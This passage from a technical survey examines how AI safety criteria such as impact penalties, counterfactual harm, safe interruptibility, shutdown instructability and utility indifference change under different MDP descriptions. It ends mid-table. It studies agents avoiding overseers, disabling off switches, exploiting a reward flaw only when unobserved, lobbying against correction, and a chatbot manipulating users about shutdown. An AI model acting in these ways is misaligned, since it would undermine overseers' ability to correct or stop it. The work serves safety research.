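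The main version of the proposal can avoid these problems because it allows a goal to be a set of states. If the goal "reach the terminal state" becomes "reach any of the four copies", the person reaches it with certainty in all three descriptions, and power stays at 1 bit. But the modeller then has to decide which states to group together. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find failures in the approach, and list the granularity of the world model and the choice of goals among the places where "wishful thinking" could enter.

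### Duplicated buttons and imperfect choosers

The people in the examples so far always choose the best action for their goal. Heitzig and Potham also allow for mistakes. Several of their examples use a *softmax* or Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is how well the action serves the person's goal. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. In this model, too many options can reduce a person's power. If each of $k$ buttons leads to a different outcome, a robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding buttons, but power is highest at $k=(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$, or about six buttons when $\beta$ and $\zeta$ are both 2.

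Adding a button that leads to no new outcome also changes the softmax model's predictions. Suppose a person in a lift wants the top floor, and the lift has one button for the top floor and one for the basement. Let $u$ be 1 for a top-floor button and 0 for a basement button, with $\beta=1$. The person presses the top-floor button with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. Adding a second basement button lowers this to $e/(e+2)$, or 58%. If the second button is for the top floor instead, the probability of pressing either top-floor button is 84%. All three lifts are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism that merges buttons with the same effect.

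Optimal choice doesn't have this problem, because adding a duplicate never changes the maximum. Softmax adds up the weights of all the actions, so a duplicated action counts twice. The robot in this proposal also chooses by softmax, to limit the damage from errors in its measure of power, so it has the same problem. If the robot has two actions, one better than the other by 1 bit, and its $\beta$ is 1, it chooses the better one two-thirds of the time. Duplicating the worse action reduces this to half.

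Economists know this as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. If commuters are equally likely to drive or take a red bus, adding an identical blue bus should not change the share who drive, but softmax predicts that it falls from one half to one third.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, offer a repair for robots that predict human behaviour. They divide the weight of each option by the number of options similar to it. For single actions, the rule is

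$$P(a)\propto\frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}\sigma(a,a')},$$

where $\sigma(a,a')$ is 1 for identical actions, close to 0 for very different ones, and in between for the rest. In the lift with two basement buttons, each of these gets half its former weight, and the probability of pressing the right button returns to 73%.

Bobu and colleagues apply the rule to whole trajectories and calculate similarity from a list of features, such as how close a robot arm comes to an obstacle. The fix works for exact duplicates that have the same features. If the designer includes button colour as a feature and gives it enough weight, a red and a blue basement button count as two options again, and the prediction falls back towards 58%.

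## Inaction baselines, counterfactuals and the length of a time step

Relative reachability and AUP compare what an agent did with what would have happened otherwise. To apply them, a designer must choose which action counts as doing nothing, how random events would have turned out in the counterfactual, and how long a time step lasts. The equivalences described so far don't determine any of this, so a criterion that depends on these choices can give different results for equivalent environments, and sometimes for the same MDP.

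### Baselines and their faults

In the sushi grid, a penalty with the starting-state baseline applies to every change since the start, including the customer eating the dish, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The inaction baseline avoids it because the customer would also have eaten the dish if the agent had never acted.

The inaction baseline has a different fault, called *offsetting*. In the vase grid, the vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Once the agent has collected its reward for the rescue, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

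The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. After the rescue, doing nothing for a step leaves the vase intact, so the agent incurs no further penalty. But comparing states immediately after an action misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore add *inaction rollouts*. They let the agent do nothing from then on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. If $s_{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction from $s$, the penalty replaces each value $V_x(s)$ with

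$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x(s_{(k)}).$$

Rollouts can penalize the agent for damage that it later prevents. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout from the open door includes the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty for opening the door, even if it closes the door a moment later.

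Closing the door is also offsetting, but in this case people want it. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo things it did only as a means, such as opening a door, but not the results of its task, such as saving a vase. They conclude that no existing baseline allows only the first kind of offsetting. One proposal is to use the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it would keep earning rewards after finishing.

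### Which action does nothing?

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This is an additional assumption about the MDP, because the transition probabilities don't show which action is the no-op.

A homomorphism can relabel actions differently in each state. If it maps action $a$ in state $s$ to $g_s(a)$, the no-op $\varnothing$ becomes $g_s(\varnothing)$. AUP's penalty stays the same if the designer uses $g_s(\varnothing)$ as the new no-op and maps the auxiliary rewards through the same homomorphism.

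Sometimes this is impossible. Suppose a vase stands on a trolley. On a level floor, the trolley rolls away and breaks the vase only if the robot uses its arm. On a ramp, the trolley rolls away unless the robot uses its arm to hold it. If the two places have the same labels and rewards, a homomorphism can merge them into one state with the actions "stay" and "roll".

Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for an intact vase, with a value of 1 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks. Before scaling, the AUP penalty is 1 for breaking the vase on the floor and 1 for saving it on the ramp. The merged state can't reproduce both penalties, because on the floor the no-op corresponds to "stay" and on the ramp it corresponds to "roll". To preserve the penalty, a homomorphism may merge two states only if it maps their no-ops to the same action. Strict bisimulation already keeps the floor and ramp states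 separate because it matches actions by name.

The ramp also shows that inaction can be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably causes a crash. They suggest replacing the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, but note that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. A designer can lift such a policy in the same way as any other.

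Armstrong and Levinstein earlier proposed defining inaction as the agent never having been deployed. This can give a different baseline from switching the agent off, because a switched-off robot may still block a corridor. No action in the MDP makes the robot absent, so the modeller has to separately describe the world without it.

### Would the vase have broken anyway?

In a deterministic environment, the no-op leads to a single baseline state. If the environment is stochastic, the MDP gives only a probability distribution over baseline states. Suppose a vase breaks with probability 1/2 whether the agent acts or waits. At least three mechanisms could produce these probabilities.

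| Mechanism | If the agent acts, the vase breaks on | If the agent waits, the vase breaks on | Chance that acting breaks a vase that waiting would have spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin with a fixed meaning | heads | heads | 0 |
| A separate coin for each action | heads of coin 1 | heads of coin 2 | 1/4 |
| One coin whose meaning flips | heads | tails | 1/2 |

The agent never makes a difference to the outcome under the first mechanism and always does under the third. Yet all three mechanisms give the same MDP, with the same states, actions and probabilities, so no equivalence between MDPs, however strict, can distinguish them.

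The AUP penalty is zero in every row, because AUP compares expected values and the vase has the same chance of surviving either way. But suppose a designer simulates one baseline state for each actual state and penalizes the agent by 1 whenever the vase is broken only in the actual state. The average penalty is then 0, 1/4 or 1/2, depending on how the simulator uses its random numbers.

A *structural causal model* supplies the missing information. It writes the next state as $S'=f(S,A,U)$, where the background variable $U$ contains all the randomness. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened with the same $U$ but a different action. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that an MDP is sufficient for predicting future states and designing policies, but not for answering such questions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*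 (2025) calls the transition probabilities the interventional distribution, meaning the distribution of results when someone sets the state and action. These probabilities don't determine the joint distribution of the results of two different actions under the same $U$.

### Definitions of harm

Some definitions of harm need exactly this information. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare a person's utility $U$ with what it would have been under a default action $\bar a$. If the agent takes action $a$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

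$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}.$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have produced. If an intact vase has utility 1 and a broken one 0, the last column of the table lists the expected harm of acting instead of waiting.

In their main example, half of all untreated patients die of a disease. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at recovery rates can't tell them apart. But the first treatment never harms anyone, while 10% of patients given the second die when they would have survived untreated.

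Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The MDP determines this difference but not its two parts. An agent that maximises expected utility needs only the difference, but a harm-averse agent, which subtracts an extra $\lambda h$ from utility for harm $h$, also needs to know the parts.

They also prove that no "factual" objective, meaning one that depends only on actions and outcomes, can avoid needless harm in every environment. The proof uses environments with identical outcome statistics. In one, action $a_1$ does more harm than $a_2$, and in another it does less, although both actions always have the same expected utility. A factual objective must rank the two actions the same way in both environments, so in at least one it allows the more harmful choice. The same argument shows that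 no formula based on the MDP alone can calculate this kind of harm.

The default must also be specified. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say that an event harms someone if it causes their utility to fall below a default level, and accept that people may disagree about the right level. Suppose an AI system overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family may compare this with a human doctor's diagnosis. The hospital may argue that using the system was the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

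The definition by Beckers and colleagues also depends on which intermediate events the model includes. In one example, a drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees die either way, so comparing outcomes shows no harm. But the definition uses an account of causation that allows some actual facts to be held fixed. If we hold fixed that the rebels killed nobody, the refugees would have survived without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths. If "dead" is the only label, however, "killed by the bomb" and "killed by the rebels" are bisimilar, and merging them removes the fact that must be held fixed. Richens and colleagues object that this approach sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is intractable for all but simple causal models.

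### What the probabilities can still settle

A designer who doesn't know the causal model can use a bound. The probability that a patient dies after treatment and would have lived without it can't exceed the probability of dying after treatment, or the probability of surviving without it. For both treatments this gives

$$P(\text{lives untreated, dies treated})\le\min\{0.5,\,0.2\}=0.2.$$

Richens and colleagues show that an agent that uses such an upper bound in place of the true harm is at least as cautious as its designer intended. The bound depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, so it is the same in all equivalent descriptions. The drawback is that the harmless treatment looks as dangerous as the deadly one.

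*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives bounds on counterfactual probabilities that hold for every causal model compatible with an MDP, even if its transition probabilities are known only to within a range from data. One use is to find the smallest change to a sequence of medical decisions that would have led to a better outcome under all of these models. Without further assumptions, the bounds are often uninformative. For instance, if the agent acted and the vase broke, the probability that the vase would have survived if the agent had not acted can be anything from 0 to 1.

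To narrow the range, Lally and colleagues make several assumptions, including a common one called *counterfactual stability*. It says that a different action would have changed the outcome only if it makes another outcome more likely relative to the observed one. The vase is equally likely to break whether the agent acts or waits, so the assumption selects the coin with a fixed meaning, and the agent's choice never changes the outcome.

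But the same assumption gives the wrong answer for the deadly treatment. The odds of survival are four to one with treatment and even without it. Going without treatment makes survival relatively less likely, so stability implies that every patient who died after treatment would have died anyway, and the deadly treatment has no expected harm. An assumption like this can make harm a function of the MDP, but here it does so by ruling out the harm the definition was meant to detect.

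### Equivalences that preserve counterfactuals

The alternative is to use a stricter equivalence. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, imagines a complete list of how chance would turn out for each state, action and turn. Agents who share a list get the same result whenever they take the same action in the same state on the same turn. Two environments are *counterfactually equivalent* if, for any group of agents sharing a list, each combination of histories has the same probability in both. Ordinary equivalence requires this only for a single agent.

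Calculating expected harm requires only two such agents, one that takes the action and one that takes the default action. Counterfactual equivalence preserves the joint probabilities of what they see, so it also preserves expected harm, as long as the modeller carries the default action over to the reformulated environment and utility depends only on what the agents see and do.

Bisimulation doesn't guarantee this, even if everyone agrees on how to read an MDP causally. Armstrong assumes a separate random draw for each state, action and turn. Suppose two doors lead to the same room, where a vase breaks with probability 1/2. If the model has one state for the room, the same draw determines whether the vase breaks whichever door the agent uses, so the choice of door never affects the vase. If a modeller splits the room into two copies, one for each door, the draws become independent. With probability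 1/4, the vase then breaks if the agent uses the left door but would have survived if it had used the right. Splitting the state therefore raises the expected harm of using the left door from 0 to 1/4, although the two models are bisimilar. To prevent this, the copies must share a draw.

Armstrong also proves that, for any fixed number of turns, every environment is counterfactually equivalent to one in which chance acts only once, by choosing a hidden starting state. This turns assumptions about counterfactuals into an explicit list of hidden states. The general construction is inefficient, producing 488,281,250 states for one five-state example when eight are enough.

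*Causal abstraction* extends the idea to simplified causal models. It maps the variables of a detailed model to those of a simpler one, so that changing a variable and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding change. Some versions require only that the probabilities match after each change. They treat the coin with a fixed meaning and the coin whose meaning flips as equivalent, so they don't preserve harm. A stricter version requires agreement for each setting of the background variables. It still allows a coin to replace a die if what happens to the vase depends only on whether the roll is odd or even.

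Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, build interventions into bisimulation. Their systems consist of components, each with a rule for how it responds to the others, and an intervention replaces some of these rules. Two systems are *bisimilar under intervention* if they have the same labels, can match each other's transitions, and can match each other's interventions so that the resulting systems are again bisimilar under intervention. Such systems satisfy the same formulas in a logic that can express "some intervention makes $\varphi$ true". A partial converse holds for systems with finitely many components and behaviours.

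Their definition needs to be stricter for judging harm, because it accepts any intervention as a match. "Make the agent wait" in one model could correspond to "change how the vase responds to the coin" in the other. To preserve verdicts about harm, "make the agent wait" in one model has to correspond to the same intervention in the other. Their framework also has no probabilities, so each coin result would have to be a separate case.

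### Cutting a step in half

Suppose a robot moves a chair out of its way, walks past and puts the chair back. If all of this takes one time step, the chair ends up where it would have been if the robot had done nothing, so the robot gets no penalty under a stepwise baseline. If a modeller halves the time step, the robot gets one penalty for moving the chair away instead of leaving it there, and another for moving it back instead of leaving it out of place.

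For example, suppose an auxiliary reward favours having the chair in place, with $\gamma=0.81$ for a full step and therefore 0.9 for a half step. With values multiplied by $1-\gamma$, as in the earlier AUP example, a chair in place has value 1 and a chair half a step from its place has value 0.9. Before scaling, AUP's penalty is 0 in the full-step model and $0.1+0.1=0.2$ in the half-step model, and no penalty weight can make the two equal. Undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty in either model, because the robot can always put the chair back.

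Halving the time step can also change which of two behaviours has the larger penalty. Suppose that, for the agent that goes shopping, the only source of value is whether the vase will survive if the agent does nothing more. A coarse model treats leaving the house as one step, with or without closing the door, while a finer model treats opening and closing the door as separate steps.

| Model and penalty | Leave and close the door | Leave the door open |
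|---|---|---|
| One step, either penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Two steps, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps, losses and gains | 2 | 1 |

In the finer model, the agent gets a penalty of 1 for opening the door because the vase would then break. Closing the door saves the vase, which counts as a change from doing nothing. If the penalty covers gains as well as losses, the agent is penalized again for closing the door, so it has a reason to leave it open.

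Richens and colleagues propose a version of harm for MDPs that has a similar problem. At each step, it compares the reward the person received with the reward the default action would have brought on that step. If a drug kills a patient within one step, the reward drops immediately and the formula can count the death as harm. With shorter steps, the patient may be poisoned but alive after the first step and dead after the second. The formula then counts no harm at the first step, because the reward hasn't dropped yet, and none at the second, because by then the default action can't save the patient. Comparing the values of the two resulting states instead of their immediate rewards would account for the delayed death.

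### Stuttering and discounting

Computer scientists use *stutter equivalence* to compare models whose time steps differ in length. Two runs are stutter-equivalent if they have the same sequence of labels once we delete immediate repetitions. A run labelled "alarm, off" is equivalent to one labelled "alarm, alarm, off", in which the alarm lasts for two shorter steps.

The rule "if the alarm sounds, the robot is off at the next step" holds in the first run and fails in the second. The rule "the alarm sounds until the robot is off" holds in both. A rule of the form "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$" requires $\varphi_2$ to hold at some point and $\varphi_1$ at every earlier point, and repeating a point changes neither condition. Stuttering therefore doesn't change whether a run satisfies a rule built from labels with "until", "and" and "not", but it may change this for a rule that uses "next".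 If the time step is halved, a deadline such as "off within five steps" has to become "off within ten steps" to keep its meaning.

Shorter steps don't always produce stuttering, because they can reveal states that the coarser model skipped. If "chair in place" is a label, the half-step model includes a state where it is false and the full-step model doesn't, so the two are not equivalent. If someone might need the chair during that moment, a defender of the stepwise baseline could fairly reply that the coarse model left out something that matters. If nobody cares about the chair's brief absence, neither the labels nor the auxiliary rewards should depend on it.

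Numerical inputs need translating even when nothing new appears. If a modeller divides each step into $n$ equal parts, the discount factor has to become $\gamma^{1/n}$, and a reward $r$ spread evenly over the step has to become

$$r'=r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{1/n}}{1-\gamma}$$

for each part. In the house with the garden, the fork was worth 8.1 with $\gamma=0.9$. After halving the steps and making both changes, it is still worth 8.1. If the modeller keeps the old discount factor and reward, the garden is still worth 10, but it is now four steps away, so the value of the fork falls to about 6.6.

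Inaction baselines also need adjusting when the time step changes. An inaction baseline penalizes the agent at every step for as long as a deviation lasts, so halving the length of a step doubles the total penalty unless the designer also reduces the penalty per step. Krakovna and colleagues note that Turner's group compared inaction rollouts at a single later step. If that step is the third, the comparison detects a vase that breaks after two steps. When steps are half as long, the same vase breaks after four, and the comparison misses it. The no-op also changes, because taking one's hands off a steering wheel for a tenth of a second is very different from doing so for ten seconds.

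### Planning with skills

Instead of cutting steps, a modeller can join them into longer actions. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, define a bisimulation for agents that plan with *skills*, which are policies that run for several steps before the agent chooses again. Two histories are equivalent if the same skills are available after both, and each skill has the same expected discounted reward and the same discounted chance of ending in each class $C$,

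$$K_\gamma(C\mid h,z)=\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{\tau}\,\mathbf 1\{h'\in C\}\mid h,z\big].$$

Here $z$ is the skill, $\tau$ is the number of steps it takes, $h'$ is the history when it ends, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if $h'$ is in $C$ and 0 otherwise. If every skill lasts exactly $H$ steps, the discount is always $\gamma^H$, and the condition reduces to ordinary bisimulation with skills as actions.

Huang and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the simplified model is also optimal among policies that choose from these skills. They also prove that replacing skills with longer sequences of the same skills never requires a finer division into states, and may allow a coarser one. In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, a model with 20-step skills kept 56 bits of information about each state, while a model with five-step skills and a looser limit on information kept 121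 bits. The 20-step model still recorded the robot's position more accurately. Longer skills generally led the models to discard details about joints and velocities.

The definition preserves the information the agent needs to collect reward, but not all the information a safety rule may require. Suppose a skill takes the robot across a room, and from one starting point the robot briefly covers a security camera. If the skill has the same reward, duration and final class from another starting point where the camera stays clear, the two starting points are equivalent under the definition, even though crossing from the first breaks a rule that the camera must never be covered. The modeller can fix this by recording, in the state at the end of each skill, whether the robot has ever covered the camera.

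Skills of variable length create a subtler problem, because $K_\gamma$ combines the probability of an outcome with the time taken to reach it. In the following example, $\gamma=1/2$ and all rewards during the skill are zero.

| Starting point | Ends "off" | Ends "on" |
|---|---|---|
| A | probability 2/3, after two steps | probability 1/3, after one step |
| B | probability 1/3, after one step | probability 2/3, after two steps |

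All four discounted probabilities are 1/6, since $\tfrac23\times\tfrac14=\tfrac13\times\tfrac12$. A and B are therefore equivalent, although the robot switches off twice as often from A. A rule that requires shutdown with probability at least 1/2 holds at A but fails at B. The labels "off" and "on" don't prevent A and B from being merged. An equivalence that also preserves such rules has to compare the probability of each outcome separately from its duration, or use skills of fixed length.

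### Trajectories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a safety condition that depends directly on duration. It requires an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where length means the time before shutdown. Such an agent may prefer a productive ten-minute run to an idle one, but it has no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run. The condition is meant to keep the agent from making sacrifices to delay or hasten its shutdown.

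Ordinary bisimulation preserves this condition if "off" is a label, because matching runs reach "off" in the same number of steps. Dividing every step into the same number of parts also preserves the condition for existing trajectories, because runs of equal length remain equal in length.

Dividing time steps unevenly can change whether an agent satisfies a condition that allows preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Suppose that each door in the house leads to shutdown after two steps. The agent may prefer one door to the other, because both trajectories have the same length. If a modeller describes the walk through the left hall in two steps instead of one, the lengths become three and two, and the same preference violates the condition, even though the two descriptions are stutter-equivalent. A designer can avoid the problem by including a clock in both descriptions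 and measuring length in seconds.

The designer then has to choose how precise to make the clock. If it counts whole minutes, shutdown after 10 seconds and shutdown after 50 seconds can both count as one minute. The condition would then allow the agent to prefer the later shutdown, and perhaps to give up something for the extra 40 seconds. If the clock counts milliseconds, the condition rules this out, but it also forbids a preference between a very useful run and a useless one that ends a millisecond earlier. Unlike the number of bays in a garage, the precision of the clock affects how the agent should behave, so the designer has to choose it according to how much delay in shutdown would be dangerous.

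## Shutdown, oversight and the line between agent and environment

Whether an agent satisfies Thornley's condition depends on how the modeller measures time. Other conditions on shutdown depend on where the modeller draws the line between the agent and its environment. For example, a stop button can be modelled as an event in the environment or as something that replaces the agent's own choice, and the best policy may differ between the two models.

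### One button, two descriptions

A robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task. The direct route passes an overseer, who stops the robot half the time, and a stopped robot gets nothing. A detour avoids the overseer but reduces the reward by 1.

One modeller includes the overseer in the transition probabilities. If the robot chooses "go on" in front of the overseer, it reaches the finish with probability 1/2 and the state "off" with probability 1/2. Another modeller has "go on" always lead to the finish and "halt" always lead to "off", but has the overseer replace "go on" with "halt" half the time. This replacement is called an *override*, and the robot ignores it when planning.

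| How the model treats the stop | Direct route | Detour | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| As part of the transition probabilities | 5 | 9 | Detour |
| As an override that planning leaves out | 10 | 9 | Direct |

Each policy produces the same events in both descriptions. A robot on the direct route ends up switched off half the time, and a robot on the detour always finishes. The two MDPs are not bisimilar, because "go on" has different transition probabilities in each. The probabilities match only once we combine the transitions with the overrides. A criterion can therefore be invariant under bisimulation and still give a different result when a modeller moves the overseer from one part of the model to the other.

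The better description depends on why the robot stops. A robot that takes the detour is evading oversight, so a designer who wants it to accept interruptions will prefer the override. If the direct route instead had a hole in the floor that trapped half the robots, the numbers would be the same, but the designer would want the detour.

### Learning to ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as if they were part of its task, it gains a reason to stay indoors that its designer didn't intend.

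They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy. If $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi^{INT}$ is the policy it has to follow when someone interrupts it, its actual behaviour is

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ indicates whether an interruption is due in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the probability that it takes effect. $\theta$ starts below 1, so that the robot can still explore, and rises towards 1. A learning method is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, $\pi$ approaches a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted the robot again.

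An agent that accounts for interruptions when maximising reward does not have this property. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, an agent can stay put and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a place that gives 1 per step but where an interruption can send it back for a reward of 0. With $\gamma=0.5$, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the agent stays where nobody will interrupt it.

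Whether a learning algorithm behaves this way can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of each action from the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, whatever the agent does, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, even if an interruption forced it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, in finite environments where every state is reachable from every other. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead draws the next action from the agent's own policy.

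They also point out that ignoring interruptions is sometimes the wrong goal. If someone switches the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should plan for this, for example by not leaving a job half done.

### Modified-action MDPs

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this approach to a broader class of overrides. A *modified-action MDP* is an ordinary MDP with an extra function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ occurs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The function can represent a supervisor, a damaged motor or random exploration. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) represents the same situation as a causal graph, with a separate variable for the action after any override.

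In an ordinary MDP, maximising total reward and solving the equations for optimal action values lead to the same policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that these policies can differ when the agent's actions can be overridden. They also compare four algorithms on two grids. On one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. On the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

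| Algorithm | Response to overrides | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa, which updates with its own intended action | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa, which updates with the executed action | Allows for future ones but not the present one | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the most reward | Allows for all of them | Yes | No |

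Every algorithm gets one of the two grids wrong. To get both right with Q-learning, the designer has to code the off switch as an override and the whisky's effects as part of the transition probabilities. This choice depends on whether the designer wants the agent to accept the disturbance or avoid it, which the grids don't determine.

Some overrides cannot be recoded as transitions. In another of their tests, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward in either. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with "abort", for a reward of −3. The same action in the same real state can therefore have different results, depending on what the policy would do in the simulation. Transition probabilities cannot express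 this because they depend only on the current state and action. Recoding works only when the override depends solely on the policy's behaviour in the current state.

Evolution strategies earned the most reward on this test by behaving honestly in the simulation and exploiting the flaw only outside it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor caught them every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these low-scoring agents may be preferable, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

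If a modeller splits states into copies and carries the overrides over to the copies, Q-learning still approaches the same values, because they are the optimal values of the underlying MDP. Its indifference to the overseer is therefore invariant under bisimulation, provided everyone agrees on which events are overrides.

### What obedience requires of a model

An agent that ignores the possibility of being shut down may not obey a request to shut down. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalises obedience as part of a condition called *shutdown instructability*, a version of *corrigibility*, which is the property of accepting correction without undermining it. In the paper's model, $H=0$ means that the person requests shutdown, $S=0$ means that the system has shut down, $U$ is the person's utility, and $o$ is the person's observations. The intervention $do(H=0)$ imposes a shutdown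 request, and $U_{S=0}$ is what the utility would be if shutdown were forced.

| Condition | Formula | What the model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | $P(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1$ | Labels for the request and for shutdown, and a way to impose a request |
| Vigilance | If $E[U\mid o]<E[U_{S=0}\mid o]$, then $H=0$ | The same labels, the person's utility and observations, and a way to impose shutdown |
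| Caution | $E[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$ | The shutdown label, a way to impose shutdown, and the person's utility with its zero point |

Vigilance means that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can see, letting the agent continue looks worse than stopping it. The agent must not prevent this request by deceiving them. Caution rules out cases where the agent makes itself so indispensable that even a well-informed person would never dare switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the person's expected utility is at least zero.

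A weaker form of obedience, $P(H=0,\,S\neq 0)=0$, requires only that the agent shut down whenever someone actually requests it. With the labels "requested" and "off", this is an ordinary condition on which states are reached, so bisimulation preserves it. But an agent that persuades everyone not to make requests satisfies it trivially. Full obedience also covers how the agent would respond to requests that nobody makes under its actual policy. To test it, a modeller has to impose a request without changing the rest of the situation, which requires causal information that an MDP alone doesn't supply.

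The label for the request matters even when the agent shuts down at the right times. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its users into giving the opposite of the instruction they should give, and then does the opposite of what they say. It shuts down for the users who are better off without it, just as an honest and obedient chatbot would. The two look the same in a model that labels only "off" and records the user's utility. But if a user's values changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to do as it was told, only the honest one would still serve them.

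Whether an operator is vigilant depends on what they observe, which MDPs don't usually include. Suppose letting a machine run is worth −5 to the operator when it is faulty, which happens one time in ten, and 2 otherwise. Shutting it down is worth 0. An operator who can't see the fault expects 1.3 from letting it run, so they are vigilant even if they never request shutdown. Now suppose a warning light shows the fault and the operator ignores it. When the light is on, they should expect −5 from letting the machine run, so they are no longer vigilant. The states, transitions, utilities and requests are the same in both cases, and only the operator's observations differ. A modeller therefore has to keep these observations along with the labels.

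Whether an agent counts as cautious depends on the zero point of the utility scale. Adding 5 to every utility does not change the best policy or whether the agent is vigilant. But it raises the expected utility of shutdown from, say, −1 to 4, so an agent that failed the caution condition now passes it. Carey and Everitt interpret zero as a neutral level, so a modeller who shifts the scale has to shift the threshold by the same amount.

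### Separating the input terminal from the rest

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to correction. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, designs an agent with an input terminal through which people can upload a new reward function, including one that makes the agent switch itself off. Each state has the form $(i,p,x)$, where $i$ is the reward function that the terminal currently supplies, $p$ is the one it supplied a step earlier, and $x$ is the rest of the world. The agent maximises the discounted sum of

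$$R=i(x,x')+V^*_p(i,p,x)-V^*_i(i,p,x).$$

Here $V^*_p$ and $V^*_i$ are the optimal values of the state if the old or the new reward function, respectively, applied forever. As long as nobody uses the terminal, $i=p$ and the two values cancel. If people upload a function that makes the future worth less to the agent, the difference between the two values compensates the agent exactly for the loss.

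Holtman tested this on a simulated car factory. The agent begins with a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide that they want electric cars and upload a new reward function that gives −2 for each petrol car. The agent can divert a tenth of its production to lobbying, which delays the decision. With the compensation, the agent never lobbied. Without it, the agent lobbied at every level of lobbying power above zero and sometimes prevented the upload altogether.

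The indifference property behind this result says that the agent's choices do not depend on who or what controls the terminal. To state it precisely, Holtman splits the transition probabilities into two factors:

$$P(i',p',x'\mid i,p,x,a)=P^I(i'\mid i,p,x,a)\;P^X(x'\mid i,p,x,a)\quad\text{if }p'=i,$$

and zero otherwise. The property holds if replacing $P^I$ with any other distribution, while keeping $P^X$, never changes the agent's optimal actions. The proof assumes that $i$ and $p$ affect the rest of the world only through what the agent does.

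This definition can fail when a modeller merely renames the states. For example, if we ignore $p$, a state might consist only of the terminal's setting and which cars the public wants. The public wants electric cars and will continue to, and the terminal is equally likely to supply the petrol or the electric function at the next step. A second modeller records the terminal's setting and whether it matches what the public wants. These two facts determine what the public wants, so the models have the same four states under different names and are isomorphic.

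| Terminal at the next step | What the public wants | Does the terminal match? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | Electric | No | 1/2 |
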